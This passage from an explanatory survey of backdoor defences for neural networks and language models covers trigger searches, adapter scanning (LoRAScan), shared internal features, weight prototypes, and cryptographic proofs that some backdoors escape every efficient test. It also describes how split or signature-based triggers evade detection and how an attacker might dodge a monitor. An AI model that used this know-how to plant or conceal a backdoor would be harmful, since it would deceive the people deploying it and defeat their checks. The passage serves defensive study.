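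Some of these comparisons still work against a split trigger. The 2025 study that grouped training examples by their answers caught at least 97% of the examples containing a two-word trigger, though the attacker had not designed that trigger to evade the method.

These methods are also useless to someone who downloads a finished model without its training data. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that many detection methods, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, have this problem.

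### Searching the model for its trigger

A defender can run a model on any input, as often as necessary, and see what it does, whereas a bank can't replay a customer's week with different deposits.

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this freedom to search for a small change to the input that forces one particular answer. For each possible answer t, it looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p to put there. It minimises

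L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

averaged over a set of clean images x. The first term measures how far the model f is from answering t, and the second penalises large masks. If one answer needs a much smaller mask than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels, the median distance from that figure is 10 pixels, and one answer needs only 16 pixels. Neural Cleanse gives that answer an anomaly score of (100 − 16) / (1.4826 × 10), or 5.7, and the usual cut-off is 2.

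The mask can cover any part of the image, so one search can in principle find several distant fragments even if the defender doesn't know beforehand that they belong together. But the search favours small patches, so it would do badly on the trigger made of two ordinary faces, each of which fills much of the picture.

Searches like this also depend on partial progress. If the fragments add up in the raw score, each one found raises the score a little, so the search can collect them one at a time. Under the all-required rule, finding three of the four fragments has no effect on the score, so the search gets no signal to keep them. How easily a defender can find the fragments therefore depends partly on whether they add up inside the network, which is still unanswered.

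Popovic and colleagues search for a trigger by changing a candidate at random and usually keeping the change if the attack works better. This search needs a way to measure partial progress. The attack success rate is a poor guide because it changes only when a decision flips, so they use a continuous measure that also registers small improvements. Its correlation with the real success rate is 0.9998. They report almost perfect detection of image triggers such as patches, filters and warps.

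Text is harder to search because a word can't change by a small amount. The time needed to try every combination grows quickly with the number of words in each one. A list of 1,000 candidate words contains 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. At 1,000 tests a second, the pairs would take just over eight minutes and the sets of four about 16 months.

Testing many words at once could be much faster. A prompt with 500 of the 1,000 words, chosen at random, contains all four trigger words about one time in 16. With 36 such prompts, there is a 90% chance that at least one contains all four, and the defender could then shorten that prompt step by step. But the backdoor might not activate in such a strange prompt. In the "James Bond" experiment, the second name added almost nothing when it was 20 words from the first, and Huang and colleagues trained their trigger to work only when each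 word was in its assigned part of the prompt.

Another approach is to have a language model propose triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a set of partly poisoned training examples and let it revise its guesses based on the suspect model's responses. They then retrained the suspect model on examples that contained the guessed trigger but had the correct label. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, none of them composite, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%.

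The method reduced the success rate to about 5% for whole-sentence triggers and about 15% for rare-word triggers. The researchers suggest that sentence triggers are easier to learn because part of the sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor. Partial matches would not help the search find a strictly conjunctive trigger.

### Trying candidates one at a time

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen*, the largest recent test of trigger searches. They assumed that the defender can read a model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

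The simplest search worked best. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the misbehaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never the real trigger.

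Those other strings are a problem for the ranking too. In one model trained to classify harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. The real trigger still ranked first, but the ranking was weak evidence of which candidate the attacker had planted. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. The researchers reduced such false leads with a second measure, based on how strongly the input interacts with the weights that control the misbehaviour.

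The researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates, so the test measures how well a defender can recognise a trigger, not whether the defender would have thought to try it. None of the five trigger types required separate pieces to be present together. A trigger that did would defeat this search, because each piece alone would rank no higher than an ordinary word. Testing every pair of the 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts would take about 43 billion model runs, compared with 3.6 million for single candidates.

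### Letting the network do the adding

The network itself has to combine the fragments of a conjunctive trigger to respond to it. A defender who can read the network's internal values can look for the combined result instead of the individual fragments.

Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, apply this to adapters, small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour while leaving its original weights alone. Many people download adapters from strangers. At each place where an adapter attaches to the model, the layer's output becomes

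W₀h + (α/r)BAh

where h is the layer's input, W₀ is the original weight matrix, and A and B are the adapter's matrices. A compresses the input into r numbers, B expands them again, and α sets the strength of the change. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed values for each token in the prompt. Each attachment site gets the score

s = M log(1 + M/ā)

where M is the largest of these sizes and ā is their average. The score is high if a few tokens produce a sharp spike.

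Before using an adapter, the defender runs 40 clean prompts through it and keeps the 5% of sites whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan expresses the score at each of these sites in standard deviations from its usual value and averages the results. It rejects the prompt if the average is too high.

Obidov and Guo tested 75 backdoored adapters on five language models. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. ONION rejected 72.1% and accepted 94.4%. The choice of sites made a large difference:

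| Sites that LoRAScan monitored | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The steadiest 5% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| All sites | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 98.5% |
| Last layer only | 12.4% | 98.3% |

As with the 400 scores, adding up everything worked worse than adding up only the right part. The defender could find that part using clean prompts alone, by looking for sites that are normally steady, where a spike is easier to see. This partly substitutes for the account holder's name, because it shows where to look for the trigger words' effect, although it doesn't identify the words.

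Obidov and Guo give no separate result for composite triggers, which appeared in a fifth of the triggered prompts (2,495 of 12,475). But LoRAScan missed only about 188 triggered prompts in total, so it caught at least 92% of those with composite triggers, even if every miss was one of them. Splitting the trigger therefore gave the attacker little protection here. Obidov and Guo note that an attacker who knew about LoRAScan might train an adapter to produce smaller spikes.

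False alarms are still a problem. The researchers set a limit that would let through about 99.9% of clean prompts if the scores followed a normal distribution, but it rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. If 100 prompts in a million contained a trigger, the defender would get about 98 correct alarms and 34,000 false ones.

### What different backdoors have in common

A defender can also combine evidence from several backdoors to recognise a new one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In one model with eight billion weights, the paper compared the ten features that changed most under each of three backdoors. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of them.

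These features helped cause the behaviour. Suppressing one of them completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, although the researchers had not used that backdoor to find the features. That backdoor's example prompt has trigger markers in two places, so the defender may have disabled a split trigger without finding its pieces. Suppressing the same feature had little effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the model's weights directly.

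Detection was less successful than control. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts for one backdoor, then applied it to other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Those figures combine results for several backdoors, so they don't show how well the classifier detected the trigger with two markers.

In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for common patterns in the weights. They train pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. They average these differences over many attacks to get a prototype of how a backdoor changes a model's weights. To repair a suspect model, they break down the difference between its weights and the original model's into components, then shrink the components that resemble the prototype.

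This worked well on the two-word trigger of Huang's team. Across five datasets and two models, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 68–100% to 4.4–16.5%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The prototype never came from the dataset under test, but the simulated attacks probably included composite triggers, which would make the test easier.

A second experiment came closer to testing the repair on a new type of attack. The trigger's parts appeared in different turns of a conversation, whereas the prototypes came from classification tasks. The repair reduced the attack's success rate from 59.5% to 8.5% in one model and from 77% to 6% in the other.

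Detecting the composite backdoor in the weights looks harder than repairing it. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the changes in a model's weights resembled the prototype. The average score was 0.491 for clean models and 0.540 for models with the composite backdoor, a difference of only a third of the reported standard deviation for clean models. A backdoor inserted by direct editing scored 2.108.

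But the difference was clearer in the MLP blocks than in the average. There, the resemblance rose from 0.398 to 0.505, and the reported standard deviation for clean models was only 0.006. In other parts of the network, it barely changed or fell. The researchers suggest that such measurements could help diagnose a backdoored model, but they didn't test them as an alarm. A useful alarm would probably have to total the measurements from the MLP blocks separately, much as a bank totals each customer's transactions separately.

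### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results of this kind, which differ in how much access the test has to the model.

In the first, the defender can run the model but can't read its weights. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only someone with a secret key can produce. One part of the input serves as the message and another as the signature, and the backdoor activates only if they match. As long as nobody can forge signatures, no efficient test can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This is an extreme version of the all-required rule, since an almost correct signature has no effect. But someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

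The second result holds even when the test can read both the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain training methods. One of these, random Fourier features, transforms the input using randomly chosen waves and then learns how to weight them. The attacker creates the backdoor by drawing the random numbers for these waves from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

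These proofs rule out a general test that finds every backdoor, even for a defender with full access. Ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. The ones in the 2026 tests came mostly from poisoned examples and usually left traces inside the model.

A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. In 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as a linear function of the input. If f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can therefore pick r at random, run the model on x + r and r rather than on a suspicious input x, and subtract the second answer from the first. If each of these two inputs is close to a random input and the model is wrong on only 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. This holds even if the attacker chose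 x, because the attacker does not choose the two inputs the model receives. Repeating the process with new values of r makes an error even less likely.

The proof covers linear functions, polynomials and some other functions with suitable structure. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the correct answers to questions in ordinary language.

For language models, methods that disable backdoors without finding the trigger have only experimental support. The repair in *Plato's Form* is one example. Mahmoud and colleagues tried another, blocking their five shared features while a model trains on poisoned data. In the model with eight billion weights, a backdoor that produced harmful answers worked 3% of the time with this defence, down from 95%. In a smaller model from another family, a backdoor that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country still worked 29% of the time, against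 32% without the defence.
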